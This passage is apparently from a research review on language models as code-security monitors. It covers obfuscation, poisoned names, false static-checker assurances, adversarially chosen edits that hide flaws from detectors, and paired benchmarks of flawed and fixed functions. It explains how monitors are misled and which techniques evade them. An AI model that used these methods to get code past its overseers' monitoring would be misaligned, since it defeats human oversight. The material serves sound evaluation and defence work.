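The same mechanism could produce false alarms in a security monitor. Words such as `inject` and `payload` are common in attacks, but programmers also use them in routine code that connects components or sends messages. A monitor that gives such words too much weight would flag harmless code. Hiding the names might reduce its false positive rate but make it miss more attacks. Neumüller and colleagues tested only algorithm recognition, so they did not show whether hiding names would benefit a monitor overall.

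### Wrong names beside correct explanations

In the experiments so far, a wrong answer could mean that the model had misunderstood the code. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 could understand the code and still use the wrong names. Claude had to deobfuscate JavaScript programs, which means recovering a readable form of them. An obfuscator had encoded the names in the programs in a table of strings that Claude had to decode.

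One program was a physics simulation that draws a network by making its points push each other apart. Before obfuscating it, Guzmán Lorenzo had renamed the repulsion setting to `attraction` and the damping setting, which slows movement, to `amplification`. Claude's rewritten code contained wrong names in all eight baseline runs, sometimes together with the right ones. The same happened in all five runs with a program that finds the shortest route through a grid.

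Even so, Claude's comments or explanation correctly described the operation in 15 of the 17 runs in which a wrong name survived in the physics program. For example, the code might define `attraction` next to a comment about the strength of the repulsion. Guzmán Lorenzo scored these runs alone, knowing which names were wrong, so the exact proportion needs independent checking.

Telling Claude to check the names did not help. Guzmán Lorenzo tried three sets of instructions, one of which warned that someone might have tampered with the names, and the wrong names remained in all nine runs. Asking Claude to write an implementation from scratch worked much better. `attraction` remained in one of five runs and `amplification` in none, and all five runs on the route-finding program used correct names.

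Keeping the decoded names is defensible, because someone who asks for deobfuscation may want the original program back, and the names in the table are the best available evidence of what it contained. Claude also kept `combustion` as a name for repulsion, where the word makes no sense, which suggests that it was copying what it decoded. When the code was readable from the start, Claude corrected wrong names in every test, but each test was run only once.

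But wrong names copied into deobfuscated code can mislead whoever reads it. Guzmán Lorenzo gave a fresh copy of Claude the rewritten program, which had wrong names but correct comments, and asked it to verify each name. Claude noticed a problem in two of three runs but never fully corrected the code. A pipeline that deobfuscates code before reviewing it could therefore mislead its own reviewer. The study covered only two programs and mostly one model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

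### Working without names, or restoring them

Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, tested whether restoring names before analysis is worthwhile even if the restored names are imperfect. They used seven models and five kinds of obfuscation, including renaming. The models translated short functions from C++, Go, Java and JavaScript into Python, and the team ran the translations against the benchmark's tests.

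GPT-4.1 translated 92.9% of the original programs correctly and 90.0% of the obfuscated ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B did slightly better on obfuscated code (90.5%) than on the originals (88.3%). Some weaker models lost more. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, for example, fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. In the Java programs, renaming alone caused no loss on average. The seven models passed 58% of the programs with numbered names and 57% with random names, compared with 54% of the originals.

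These results look better than those of Le and colleagues partly because translation requires less understanding. A model can translate a function one statement at a time without knowing what the function is for. The models also received the benchmark's problem prompts where available. These prompts normally describe the task in English, so words removed from the code could still appear in the prompt.

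Six of the seven models did worse at translating obfuscated code when they restored it first and then translated their own restored version. GPT-4.1 dropped from 90.0% to 86.8%. Restoration helped with some programs. In one binary search, the obfuscator had replaced `low`, `high` and `mid` with single letters, and GPT-4.1 got the loop condition right only after restoring the names. But restoration also introduced errors. While restoring a Java function that summed a list, one model changed the loop so that it stopped one item too early.

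GPT-4.1's restorations fixed about 70% of the programs that obfuscation had broken, but broke about 8% of those that still worked. Far more programs still worked after obfuscation, so the restorations broke more programs than they fixed. In a security review, breaking a program would be worse than choosing an unhelpful name, because the monitor would be judging a different program from the one that will run.

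*More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recover the names themselves. It used 51 recent Java projects, chosen partly to make it harder for models to recall the originals from training. Three tools replaced the names of classes, methods and fields (variables that belong to a class) with short, meaningless ones. Three models then tried to spot the replaced names and, in a separate task, to suggest better ones.

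DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in July 2026, spotted wrong names fairly easily when it could look up how names were used elsewhere in the project, with an F1 score of 91.56%. Recovering the exact original names was much harder. Its best overall result was 16.42% exact matches, even though the researchers had told it which names to replace. It did best on fields, with up to 32.93% exact matches, because the code that uses a field often shows what the field holds.

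Exact matching is a strict standard, since many of the misses were sensible. In one method, Qwen3-30B recovered three of five names exactly and proposed `getResource` for `getURL` and `logger` for `log`. More surrounding code raised DeepSeek's exact matches from 9.86% with one method alone to 16.42% with the whole class and the method's direct callers and callees. But in detection, adding the whole class lowered DeepSeek's F1 score by 16 to 20 points, depending on the obfuscator.

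A restored name is therefore a model's guess about the code, even if it looks like the programmer chose it. If a monitor treats the name as independent evidence, a name based on an early misreading can seem to confirm that misreading.

### Comments and tool reports

Comments, like names, tell a reader what code means. The experiments by Moon and colleagues described earlier showed that a false comment could change GPT-4o's verdict on correct code. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether misleading comments sway frontier models.

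Many review systems also give the model notes from a static checker. A note might record whether a function checks a number before using it as a position in a list. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) investigated what happens when such notes are wrong. They used C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities, along with the fixed versions, and changed only the notes.

Some notes gave false assurances about vulnerable functions. For example, one described line 12 as checking an index before use, when the line only returned an error code. Other notes raised false alarms about fixed functions by describing a check as missing when it was there. The model could tell that either kind was false by reading the code. Liu and Gao compared the model's verdicts with these notes to its verdicts with true notes about the same operations.

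False assurances often led models to miss vulnerabilities. DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Two newer models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, each lost 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and they sometimes raised it. `deepseek-chat` cleared 79% of the fixed functions with false alarms, compared with 67% with true notes.

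The models' written answers suggest a reason. `deepseek-chat` disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. The model usually looked for and found a check that a note claimed was missing, but when a note claimed that the check existed, it often just repeated the claim. When asked in a separate request to verify each claim, it was able to refute 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

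Accuracy alone can hide this effect. A model that calls almost everything vulnerable has little room to be swayed by an alarm, and an assurance may not be enough to change its mind. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

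asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Here P is the share of verdicts of the given kind. If a model followed both kinds of false note equally, the asymmetry would be zero. Liu and Gao tested seven models not used to develop this measure. On average, false assurances made "safe" verdicts 11 percentage points more common, while false alarms made "vulnerable" verdicts 6 points less common. The average asymmetry was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive for six of the seven models. The exception, Kimi K2.6, called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes.

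True notes, by contrast, raised accuracy by only about 2 points over no notes, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Shen and colleagues found something similar when models chose between two descriptions. Most models did well without the extra words and much worse when the words were false. A developer who adds a static checker's assurances to a monitor's input may gain little from correct ones, while incorrect ones may cause the monitor to miss problems it would otherwise catch.

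Rewording the notes did not reliably fix the problem. Presenting each assurance as a claim to verify raised `deepseek-chat`'s detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions used to develop the method, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, which could have been chance. It worked better to have the model first check every note against the code in a separate step, then make its judgement with a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On 141 vulnerable functions that Liu and Gao had held back for the final test, this raised detection from 54% to 66%. For a second model, `qwen-plus`, the rise from 78% to 84% was too small to rule out chance.

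## Nineteen kinds of obfuscation tested on fifteen models

Names and comments account for only part of what is familiar in ordinary code. Programmers also write loops, store values and arrange the steps of a program in habitual ways, and obfuscation can disturb any of these habits. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, tested how 19 obfuscation techniques affect language models that look for vulnerabilities. The techniques fall into three classes:

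- Layout obfuscation changes how code is written, including its names, comments, spacing and choice of syntax, and sometimes moves part of it into a second programming language.
- Data-flow obfuscation changes how a program writes, stores or looks up its values.
- Control-flow obfuscation changes how a program's steps are arranged, for example by replacing them with coded instructions for a custom interpreter, a small program that carries those instructions out.

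### The files and the scoring

The team collected 565 files, each with a known vulnerability: 210 in Python, 143 in C, 84 in C++ and 128 in Solidity, a language for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). They combined closely related techniques into 12 treatments and had GPT-4o apply each one to every file. Fifteen models then searched the original and altered files for flaws. That gives 101,700 comparisons (565 × 12 × 15) between an original file and an altered one.

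Earlier experiments usually asked only whether code was vulnerable. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model had found the actual flaw, so they scored each report from 1 to 4:

1. The model reported no flaw.
2. It reported one or more flaws, but not the known one.
3. It reported only the known flaw.
4. It reported the known flaw along with others.

Suppose a C file lets an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. A model that reports only a memory leak scores 2, while one that reports both the leak and the out-of-bounds write scores 4. Scores of 3 and 4 count as successful detections. A downgrade is a flaw that the model found in the original file but missed in the altered one, and an upgrade is the reverse.

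Llama 3.3 70B, itself one of the 15 models under test, assigned the scores. The team had first checked its grading on 100 cases.

### Small totals and large turnover

Li and colleagues conclude that the overall numbers of successful and failed detections "remain largely unchanged" after obfuscation. Their rates imply roughly 8,900 downgrades and 7,200 upgrades, a net loss of less than 2% of all comparisons. But the net loss can be small even when many individual results change. If a model loses five of its ten original findings and gains five others, its total stays the same.

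The downgrade and upgrade rates are shares of all comparisons, including the many in which the model had missed the flaw in the original, so no downgrade was possible. The last column of the table divides the downgrades by the number of comparisons in which the model had found the flaw in the original.

| Language | Flaws found in original code, average of 15 models | Downgrades, share of all comparisons | Upgrades, share of all comparisons | Downgrades, share of earlier detections |
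|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 18% |
| C++ | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 48% |
| C | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 58% |
| Python | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 44% |

Relative to the number of detections the models made before obfuscation, Solidity was the least sensitive language. Li and colleagues describe it as the most sensitive because it had the highest rate of downgrades. In C, the average treatment removed more than half of the earlier detections, even though several treatments only changed names, comments or spacing.

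Some of this turnover probably comes from borderline answers. The team set the models to give almost the same answer each time to the same text, but a small change in the text can still change a close decision. Each model's answer on an original file is the baseline for all 12 treatments, so finding a flaw there by luck can produce up to 12 downgrades, and missing one by bad luck can produce up to 12 upgrades. The same kinds of flaw, such as memory errors and faulty access checks, were prominent among both downgrades and upgrades, which is what borderline answers would produce.

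### Which changes did the most damage

The custom interpreter hid the most flaws. Li and colleagues report that it succeeded about 80% of the time on C and C++, which apparently means that the models missed about 80% of the flaws they had found in the original files. Mixing two programming languages came next, at around 75%. Changes to names, comments and spacing generally had less effect.

The table gives the share of known flaws that a model found in each version of the files. It lists the two ways of mixing languages separately: inserting low-level assembly code into the file, and calling code written in another language.

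| Model and files | Original | Names replaced | Comments removed | Assembly inserted | Other language called | Custom interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, Solidity | 89% | 84% | 82% | 73% | 86% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3, Solidity | 83% | 77% | 88% | 81% | 87% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1, C++ | 24% | 18% | 20% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| DeepSeek R1, C | 29% | 24% | 35% | 28% | 16% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3, C | 17% | 15% | 22% | 18% | 13% | 1% |
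| GPT-4o, Python | 27% | 20% | 25% | 13% | 11% | 18% |

These totals agree with the 80% figure, although upgrades can offset downgrades in them. DeepSeek R1 lost about four fifths of its detections in both C and C++. The effect of mixing languages was much less consistent. Inserted assembly barely changed R1's total in C but cut it by more than half in C++.

The interpreter lowered scores far less in Solidity, where DeepSeek V3 lost only 3 points. The contracts were short, averaging 35 lines compared with 256 for the C files, and had only nine kinds of flaw among them. A model may therefore have found it easier to reconstruct what a contract did, or simply to guess its flaw. For o3-mini, inserted assembly lowered the score on the contracts slightly more than the interpreter did.

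Outside Solidity, the models were weak detectors even on unobfuscated code. None of the 15 found more than 29% of the known flaws in C, C++ or Python. In C, DeepSeek R1 missed about 100 of the 143 flaws in plain code, and obfuscation cut the number it found from about 41 (29%) to about seven (5%).

Removing comments sometimes raised a model's total. DeepSeek V3 rose from 83% to 88% in Solidity, and R1 from 29% to 35% in C. Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation can remove misleading cues and make a model focus on the code's operations. That is plausible because Liu and Gao found that false assurances beside the code made models miss flaws. But the gains were only about six contracts and nine C files, and extra guessing could also explain them.

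### Were the upgrades guesses?

A model that lists several flaws gets full credit if one of them is right, so it can gain upgrades by listing more. Guessing is especially effective in Solidity. If the nine kinds of flaw were equally common, a model that named three at random would include the right one a third of the time. The C files contained 119 kinds, so three random guesses would include the right one only about 2.5% of the time.

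Li and colleagues also counted how often each model reported any flaw at all, right or wrong, which makes it possible to check for guessing. The figures for DeepSeek V3 on the C files are:

| Version of the files | Reported some flaw | Reported the known flaw | Share of reports that included the known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 17% | 21% |
| Names replaced | 75% | 15% | 20% |
| Comments removed | 88% | 22% | 25% |
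| Other language called | 99% | 13% | 13% |
| Custom interpreter | 99% | 1% | 1% |

With the interpreter, V3 reported a flaw in nearly every file but named the right one in only one or two of the 143. A yes-or-no test would have made obfuscation appear to improve V3's detection from 82% to 99%. Qwen2.5 14B showed a similar jump after a much milder change, reporting a flaw in 39% of the original C files and in 80% after the names were removed.

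V3 found the known flaw in more files after comments were removed, partly because it reported flaws more often. If its extra reports had been right as often as the earlier ones, it would have found the known flaw in about 18% of the files. It found the flaw in 22%, or about five more files. V3 may also have become better at detecting the flaw, but five files are too few to establish that.

All 565 files were vulnerable, so the experiment cannot measure a false positive rate. This matters most for models that report a flaw in almost everything. GPT-4o reported a flaw in 99% of the original C files but named the known flaw in 16%. It might have reported flaws in harmless files just as often. *Digital Camouflage*, a much smaller test of obfuscation applied during compilation, included 20 secure C functions and 20 vulnerable ones. Both precision and recall fell under obfuscation.

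### Model size, reasoning and coding agents

Li and colleagues report that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, were clearly less robust, while further increases in size brought little benefit. But only two of the models were known to be smaller than 8 billion parameters, and both belonged to the Qwen family, while both 8-billion-parameter models belonged to the Llama family. The difference between 7 and 8 billion could therefore be a difference between Qwen and Llama. Elsewhere, the study describes the larger models as less stable than the smaller ones, so it gives little guidance on whether a bigger monitor would be safer.

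Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They report that these models generally did better on the original code but, in the Qwen and Llama families, were more prone to downgrades after obfuscation. Their detection rates do not support the claim about original code. The study includes six pairs of reasoning and ordinary models of the same size, each tested in four languages. In those 24 comparisons on original code, the reasoning model had the higher detection rate eight times and the lower rate 13 times, with three ties.

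Even when a reasoning model finds more flaws than another model before obfuscation, counting downgrades makes it look less robust than it is. If one model finds 80 flaws in 100 files and another finds 20, and obfuscation hides a quarter of the flaws each had found, the first model has 20 downgrades and the second has five, although they are equally robust.

Research on code translation has also given mixed results for reasoning models. *SoK* (2025), a survey with its own experiments (the title is short for "systematization of knowledge"), found that reasoning models lost more accuracy than other models on one set of altered programs. On a second set, with heavier changes to the programs' structure, they were among the most robust. Some losses had little to do with understanding code. For example, Qwen3 lost 38% of its correct translations from Python to Java, largely because it did not follow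 the format the tests required.

Li and colleagues tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and Codex running GPT-5-Codex, on only 40 files. A coding agent adds its own instructions and tools to a language model, such as a way to search for related code. For each language, the team picked the five files with the most downgrades and the five with the most upgrades among the 15 models.

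The agents usually found more of the flaws than the models did, both before and after obfuscation. It is harder to judge whether obfuscation affected them less, because the study calls the agents "substantially more robust" in one passage and describes the effects on agents and models as "almost identical" in another. The choice of files also favours the agents. The files were selected for having many downgrades, which means the 15 models did unusually badly on them after obfuscation, partly by chance. The agents' results were not used in the selection, so they would tend to look more stable on these files even if the agents were no more robust.

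Each group has only five files, so one file changes a result by 20 percentage points. Codex found the flaws in all five Solidity contracts that the team had picked because of their downgrades. It found them in only two of the five after the team inserted assembly code, but in all five after the interpreter change.

In one test, the team kept Copilot's instructions and tools but replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek V3. One Python file contained a flaw that let an attacker plant spreadsheet formulas in exported data, and obfuscation had turned its loops into functions that call themselves. DeepSeek V3 on its own and Copilot with GPT-5 both recognised the obfuscation and found the flaw. Copilot with DeepSeek V3 noticed the obfuscation but did not report the flaw. In a C++ file with inserted assembly, the same combination raised several false alarms and missed a read beyond the end of a block of memory,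 which DeepSeek V3 had found on its own. Two files are too few to establish a general weakness in Copilot, but the Python result shows that a monitor can recognise obfuscation without reporting the flaw behind it.

Newer models have superseded all 15 tested, which also included GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and the smaller Qwen and Llama models trained to reason like DeepSeek R1. GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex have successors too. The detection rates are therefore for an earlier generation of monitors, but the scoring problems would affect a test of any generation.

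### Unfamiliar code or harder code?

According to Li and colleagues, the downgrades occur because language models depend heavily on "statistical regularities in identifiers, layout, and data representations" and do not work through what the operations do. If so, obfuscation hides flaws by making the code unfamiliar.

The results fit this explanation only partly. Replacing names and removing comments destroy some of the most obvious regularities, yet most models kept most of their detections in Solidity after either change, and some found more flaws without comments. The interpreter did the most damage, but it adds work as well as making the code less familiar. To find a flaw in the altered file, a reader has to learn how the interpreter works, decode its instructions and reconstruct the original program, which would be hard for a person or for a model with no preference for familiar code.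 People are also less accurate at predicting the output of obfuscated programs. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with human reviewers, so their results cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of extra work.

Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) came closer to separating the two in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*. As a language model produces each token, it gives more weight, called attention, to some parts of the preceding text than to others. The team used a program-analysis tool to trace which parts of a Java program connected its inputs to its output, and then increased the model's attention to those parts without retraining the model or simplifying the program.

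They asked four small models whether statements about a program's output were true, and scored how much of the lost accuracy the extra attention restored:

recovery = (accuracy with steering − accuracy on obfuscated code) / (accuracy on original code − accuracy on obfuscated code)

On one set of programs, Qwen2.5 7B was right 76.5% of the time with the original code, 64.0% with obfuscated code and 77.4% with obfuscated code and steering. Obfuscation lowered its accuracy by 12.5 points and steering raised it by 13.4, a recovery of about 107%. Across four models and two sets of programs, recovery ranged from 28% to 107%. Telling the models in words to concentrate on the same parts of the program usually worked less well than steering.

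So for these models, much of the loss came from attending to the wrong parts of the code rather than from an inability to follow it. This supports the explanation based on surface cues, but the analysis tool also told the model which code mattered. A recovery above 100% suggests that this might help with ordinary programs too. The four main kinds of obfuscation in these experiments did not include a custom interpreter, which caused the largest loss reported by Li and colleagues, so it is still unclear how much of that loss steering could undo.

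### What GPT-4o may have changed

Another possible reason for the downgrades is that some of the altered files no longer contained the same flaw. Obfuscation is supposed to preserve behaviour, but GPT-4o wrote all the altered versions, and in the restoration experiments by Wen and colleagues, models rewriting short functions sometimes changed what the functions did. The interpreter change was much harder, since GPT-4o had to convert whole files, many of them hundreds of lines long, into a new set of instructions.

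Li and colleagues say they checked all 6,780 altered files by hand and corrected the errors. If these files were about as long as the originals, the team had to check some 1.2 million lines. Subtle mistakes could have survived a check of that size, particularly in files the team had deliberately made hard to read.

Li and colleagues found that models were more likely to miss a flaw when obfuscation made the code shorter or simpler than when it made the code more complex. They propose that simpler code contains fewer of the cues that models use. *SoK* reports a compatible result for unaltered C and C++ code, where models caught a larger share of the vulnerabilities in longer functions. But a rewrite could also be shorter because GPT-4o left something out. If it left out the flaw, a model that reported no flaw would be right, but the scoring would still count a downgrade.

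Running the original and altered programs on the same inputs would catch many such errors. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen did this for their Java programs and discarded any version whose results differed. This is harder with files taken from large C and C++ projects, which often will not run on their own.

### Unusual code and code chosen to mislead

Li and colleagues used treatments that made code unusual, but did not adjust them to fool any particular model. GPT-4o applied the same 12 treatments to every file, whether or not they affected the verdict. Someone trying to get a flaw past a monitor could instead look for edits that change its answer, so the average losses from preset treatments do not show how well a monitor would withstand such an attack.

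Code can also mislead without being unusual. The earlier function named `compute_max`, which added up a list, used ordinary words, so a detector based on surprise would have no basis for flagging them.

In one comparison in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026), edits chosen to mislead a detector hid 91.5% of the flaws it had caught, while random edits of the same length hid 13.2%. The chosen edits often looked unnatural, so a tool that enforces a project's naming and style rules might have flagged some of them.

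GPT-5-mini was much more resistant than the other models in that study, most of which were older. It lost 44% of its detections to at least one of the edits, while each of the other five models lost 87% or more. But GPT-5-mini also flagged 54% of a separate set of harmless functions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o, so part of its resistance may come from a general tendency to flag code as vulnerable.

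## Telling a flawed function from its fix

A security fix is often the reverse of obfuscation. It may change only a line or two, so the function looks much as it did before but no longer contains the flaw. Here is a C function after such a fix:

```c
int checksum(char *data, unsigned length) {
    char buffer[16];
    if (length > 16) return -1;
    memcpy(buffer, data, length);
    return add_bytes(buffer, length);
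}
```

The function copies `length` bytes of data into a 16-byte buffer, then adds them up. The third line is the fix. Without it, a caller who passes 20 bytes overwrites four bytes of neighbouring memory, and an attacker may be able to use that to take over the program.

Suppose a monitor compares each function with the flawed version and flags close matches. The flawed version has 35 tokens, counting each name, number and symbol as one. The fixed version has the same 35 plus ten more, so 78% of its tokens match. If another programmer writes the flawed version with different names for `data`, `length` and `buffer`, eight of the 35 tokens change and 77% match. The harmless fix is therefore slightly closer to the original flaw than the renamed copy is, so any threshold low enough to catch the copy will also flag the fix.

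Looking for a check isn't enough either. If the programmer had typed 61 instead of 16 in the third line, the function would look just as ordinary but would be unsafe for lengths from 17 to 61. A monitor has to compare the limit in the check with the size of the buffer. Deliberate sabotage can be just as hard to notice if it resembles a design choice.

### Scoring both versions

In a paired test, a model judges a flawed function and its fix separately, and gets credit only if it flags the flawed one and clears the fixed one. The best-known set of pairs is in PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues' 2024 collection of C and C++ functions. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on a newer detection system, reports that PrimeVul's test set has 435 pairs and that the two functions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. GPT-4 got 12.94% of the pairs right in 2024.

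Flipping a coin for each function would get 25% right, but it doesn't follow that GPT-4 knew less than a coin. If a monitor flags every function at random with probability *p*, the four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

- flawed version flagged, fix cleared (correct): p(1 − p)
- flawed version cleared, fix flagged (reversed): p(1 − p)
- both flagged: p²
- both cleared: (1 − p)²

If a monitor flags functions at random with probability *p*, its share of correct pairs reaches 25% only when *p* is one half. A monitor that flags nearly everything will get few pairs right and few reversed. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) therefore subtract the reversed share from the correct share. Random flagging gives a difference of zero on average for any *p*.

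They tested seven large or well-known models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul and other sources. The models saw one function at a time, without the rest of the program. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Correct | Reversed | Both flagged | Both cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 4% | 53% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 11% | 44% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 2% | 53% | 27% |
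| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 2% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10% | 3% | 41% | 45% |

All five models usually gave the flawed function and its fix the same verdict. Opus 4.8 gave different verdicts for only about 20% of the pairs, but about 90% of those were correct. The much smaller Qwen3-8B had more correct pairs than Opus but also far more reversed ones, where it flagged the fix and passed the flawed version. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 open models. For 37 of the 68 models in total, the difference between the numbers of correct and reversed pairs was too small to distinguish from zero.

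Ordinary scores don't show this problem. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score of the seven models, 0.67, although it got only 11% of the pairs right. A monitor that flagged every function would also score 0.67, because it would catch every flaw and half of the functions it flagged would be flawed.

Comparing a flawed function with its fixed version tests whether a monitor's verdict depends on the flaw. A fix usually leaves the function about as readable as before, so if a monitor gives both versions the same verdict, neither strange code nor the work of decoding it can explain the mistake it makes on one of them. Obfuscation tests can't expose a monitor whose verdict never depended on the flaw, and a monitor that misses a flaw only after heavy obfuscation may have failed just because the code was harder to decode.

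Models can err by flagging fixed code as well as by clearing flawed code that looks ordinary. Qwen3-Coder cleared both versions of many functions, while GPT-5.2 flagged both versions of most, perhaps because the functions contained risky operations such as copying memory. Making Qwen3-Coder flag code more readily would make its results more like GPT-5.2's without helping it recognise a fix.

Some pairs may also be impossible to judge from one function. In the `checksum` example, the caller might already reject lengths above 16, which would make the version without the check safe in that program. A fixed function can also contain a second, unrelated flaw, and a model that finds it will be marked wrong for a correct answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on the pairs.

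But missing information is probably not the whole explanation. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the numbers that open models compute internally as they process a function. For pairs whose two versions were nearly the same length, the probe typically ranked the flawed version as more suspicious 78% of the time. A classifier that used only the tokens in the code did so 64% of the time. The models' internal state therefore contained information that their verdicts did not reflect. But when the fix removed code instead of adding it, the probe was right only 55% of the time, so it may have detected added checks rather than safety.

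### Results with better instructions and tools

On 200 of the PrimeVul pairs, Opus 4.8 got 9% right and GPT-5.2 got 8%, no better than GPT-4 had done on the full set two years earlier. Changing a model's instructions and tools has helped more than replacing the model.

Walker (2026), in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to list the flaws in each function instead of answering yes or no. Without having to justify its findings, the model got 13.6% of the 435 pairs right. With detailed justifications and a second agent to check them, it got 23.2%. But its verdicts varied between runs. With the checking agent, it got 40% of the pairs right in at least one of three runs, and only 11% in all three. Walker works for ZeroPath, which sells more elaborate detection systems and so has an interest in showing that the model alone is not enough.

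In *MetaVul*, Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026) automated the search for better instructions. An agent repeatedly rewrote the harness (the code and instructions around the model) after seeing how earlier versions had done on 202 pairs. The team then tested the best harnesses on 430 PrimeVul pairs the agent had not seen. A harness developed with Opus 4.6 raised the newer Opus 5's score by 14.7 points, from about 21% to about 36%, judging by the ratio they report. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 25.8 points with its own harness, reaching about 39%. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite one much higher result, 64% on the 435 PrimeVul pairs, from a system in which several agents first write down how the code should behave.

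The better harnesses also made models flag less code. With the original harness, GPT-4o flagged 58% of the flawed functions and 54% of the fixed ones. With an improved harness, it flagged 43% and 33%. The gap between the two rates grew from 4 to 10 points, so GPT-4o became better at telling the versions apart, but it also missed more flaws. That might suit a team overwhelmed by false alarms, but not a monitor meant mainly to catch rare attacks.

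These scores don't necessarily conflict with the same models' results elsewhere. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported in February 2026 that AI models could find serious vulnerabilities at scale, and that Opus 4.6 was notably better at it than earlier models. A paired test penalises every alarm on a fixed function, whereas someone searching for new flaws can tolerate false alarms if they can check each candidate, for example by trying to make the program crash.

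Models do much better on some other benchmarks. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex 5.3 caught 64 of 78 vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged 11 of 72 harmless ones. The value of such a result depends on what the harmless samples are.

### Unrelated code and fixed code

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, measured how much the choice of harmless code matters. They built two datasets with the same 24,747 vulnerable C and C++ functions. The harmless examples were 19,418 fixed versions of those functions in one dataset and 19,418 unrelated functions in the other. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five existing models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on these examples.

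Some of the models learned only from the labels "vulnerable" and "safe". Others also learned from step-by-step explanations written by a larger model that had been given the correct answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Harmless code in training | Harmless code in test | Trained on explanations | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
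| Unrelated | Unrelated | No | 84% | 23% | 62 points |
| Unrelated | Fixes | No | 97% | 94% | 3 points |
| Fixes | Fixes | No | 72% | 62% | 10 points |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | Yes | 61% | 27% | 34 points |
| Unrelated | Fixes | Yes | 63% | 60% | 4 points |
| Fixes | Fixes | Yes | 49% | 43% | 6 points |

A model that easily separated vulnerable functions from unrelated code could barely separate them from their fixes. Huang and colleagues call this the "semantic trap", in which a model learns what kinds of function tend to have flaws but not what makes a particular function flawed. The F1 score is again misleading, because Qwen3-8B scored 73% while flagging 94% of the fixes as vulnerable. Flagging every function would have scored about 72%, since slightly more than half were vulnerable.

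The 94% may overstate the problem. The same model flagged 84% of vulnerable functions in one test and 97% in the other, even though both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions. This may be because some of the functions tested alongside their fixes were also in its training data, so it recognised the fixes as near copies. The models trained and tested on fixes don't have this problem, because the team kept each pair entirely in training or entirely in testing. Qwen3-8B still showed a difference of only 10 points there.

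Training on explanations made the models less likely to flag code, without clearly making them better at recognising fixes. After training on unrelated code, Qwen3-8B flagged 60% of fixes instead of 94% if it had learned from explanations, but its detection of vulnerable functions fell by about as much. Explanations did make the models less sensitive to renaming, inserted dead code and changes in spacing. These edits lowered their F1 scores by about one point at most, compared with 4 to 7 points for the models trained only on labels.

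Huang and colleagues also tested whether models did better when a fix changed more of the text. They measured the similarity of each pair with CodeBLEU, which compares wording, grammatical structure and data flow. Among the most similar pairs, Qwen3-8B trained only on labels flagged 47% of the flawed functions and 39% of the fixes. Among the least similar, it flagged 61% of the flawed functions and 33% of the fixes. All five models showed this tendency, but the correlations between similarity and performance were weak, from −0.03 to −0.07. Small changes may also be harder for anyone to judge, so the pattern doesn't prove that the models used the amount of changed text as a cue.

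The models trained on explanations showed no statistically significant link between their scores and similarity. Huang and colleagues warn against concluding that these models avoided the trap, because they caught fewer vulnerabilities and scored poorly at every level of similarity, which left less room for a link to appear.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Even a correct pair of verdicts may not mean that the model found the flaw. In an example from *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a C function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`. The flaw was actually in a call to `strncpy`, which could read past the end of a piece of memory. Claude's output described that use of `strncpy` as good practice. A programmer who followed Claude's explanation would have left the flaw in place.

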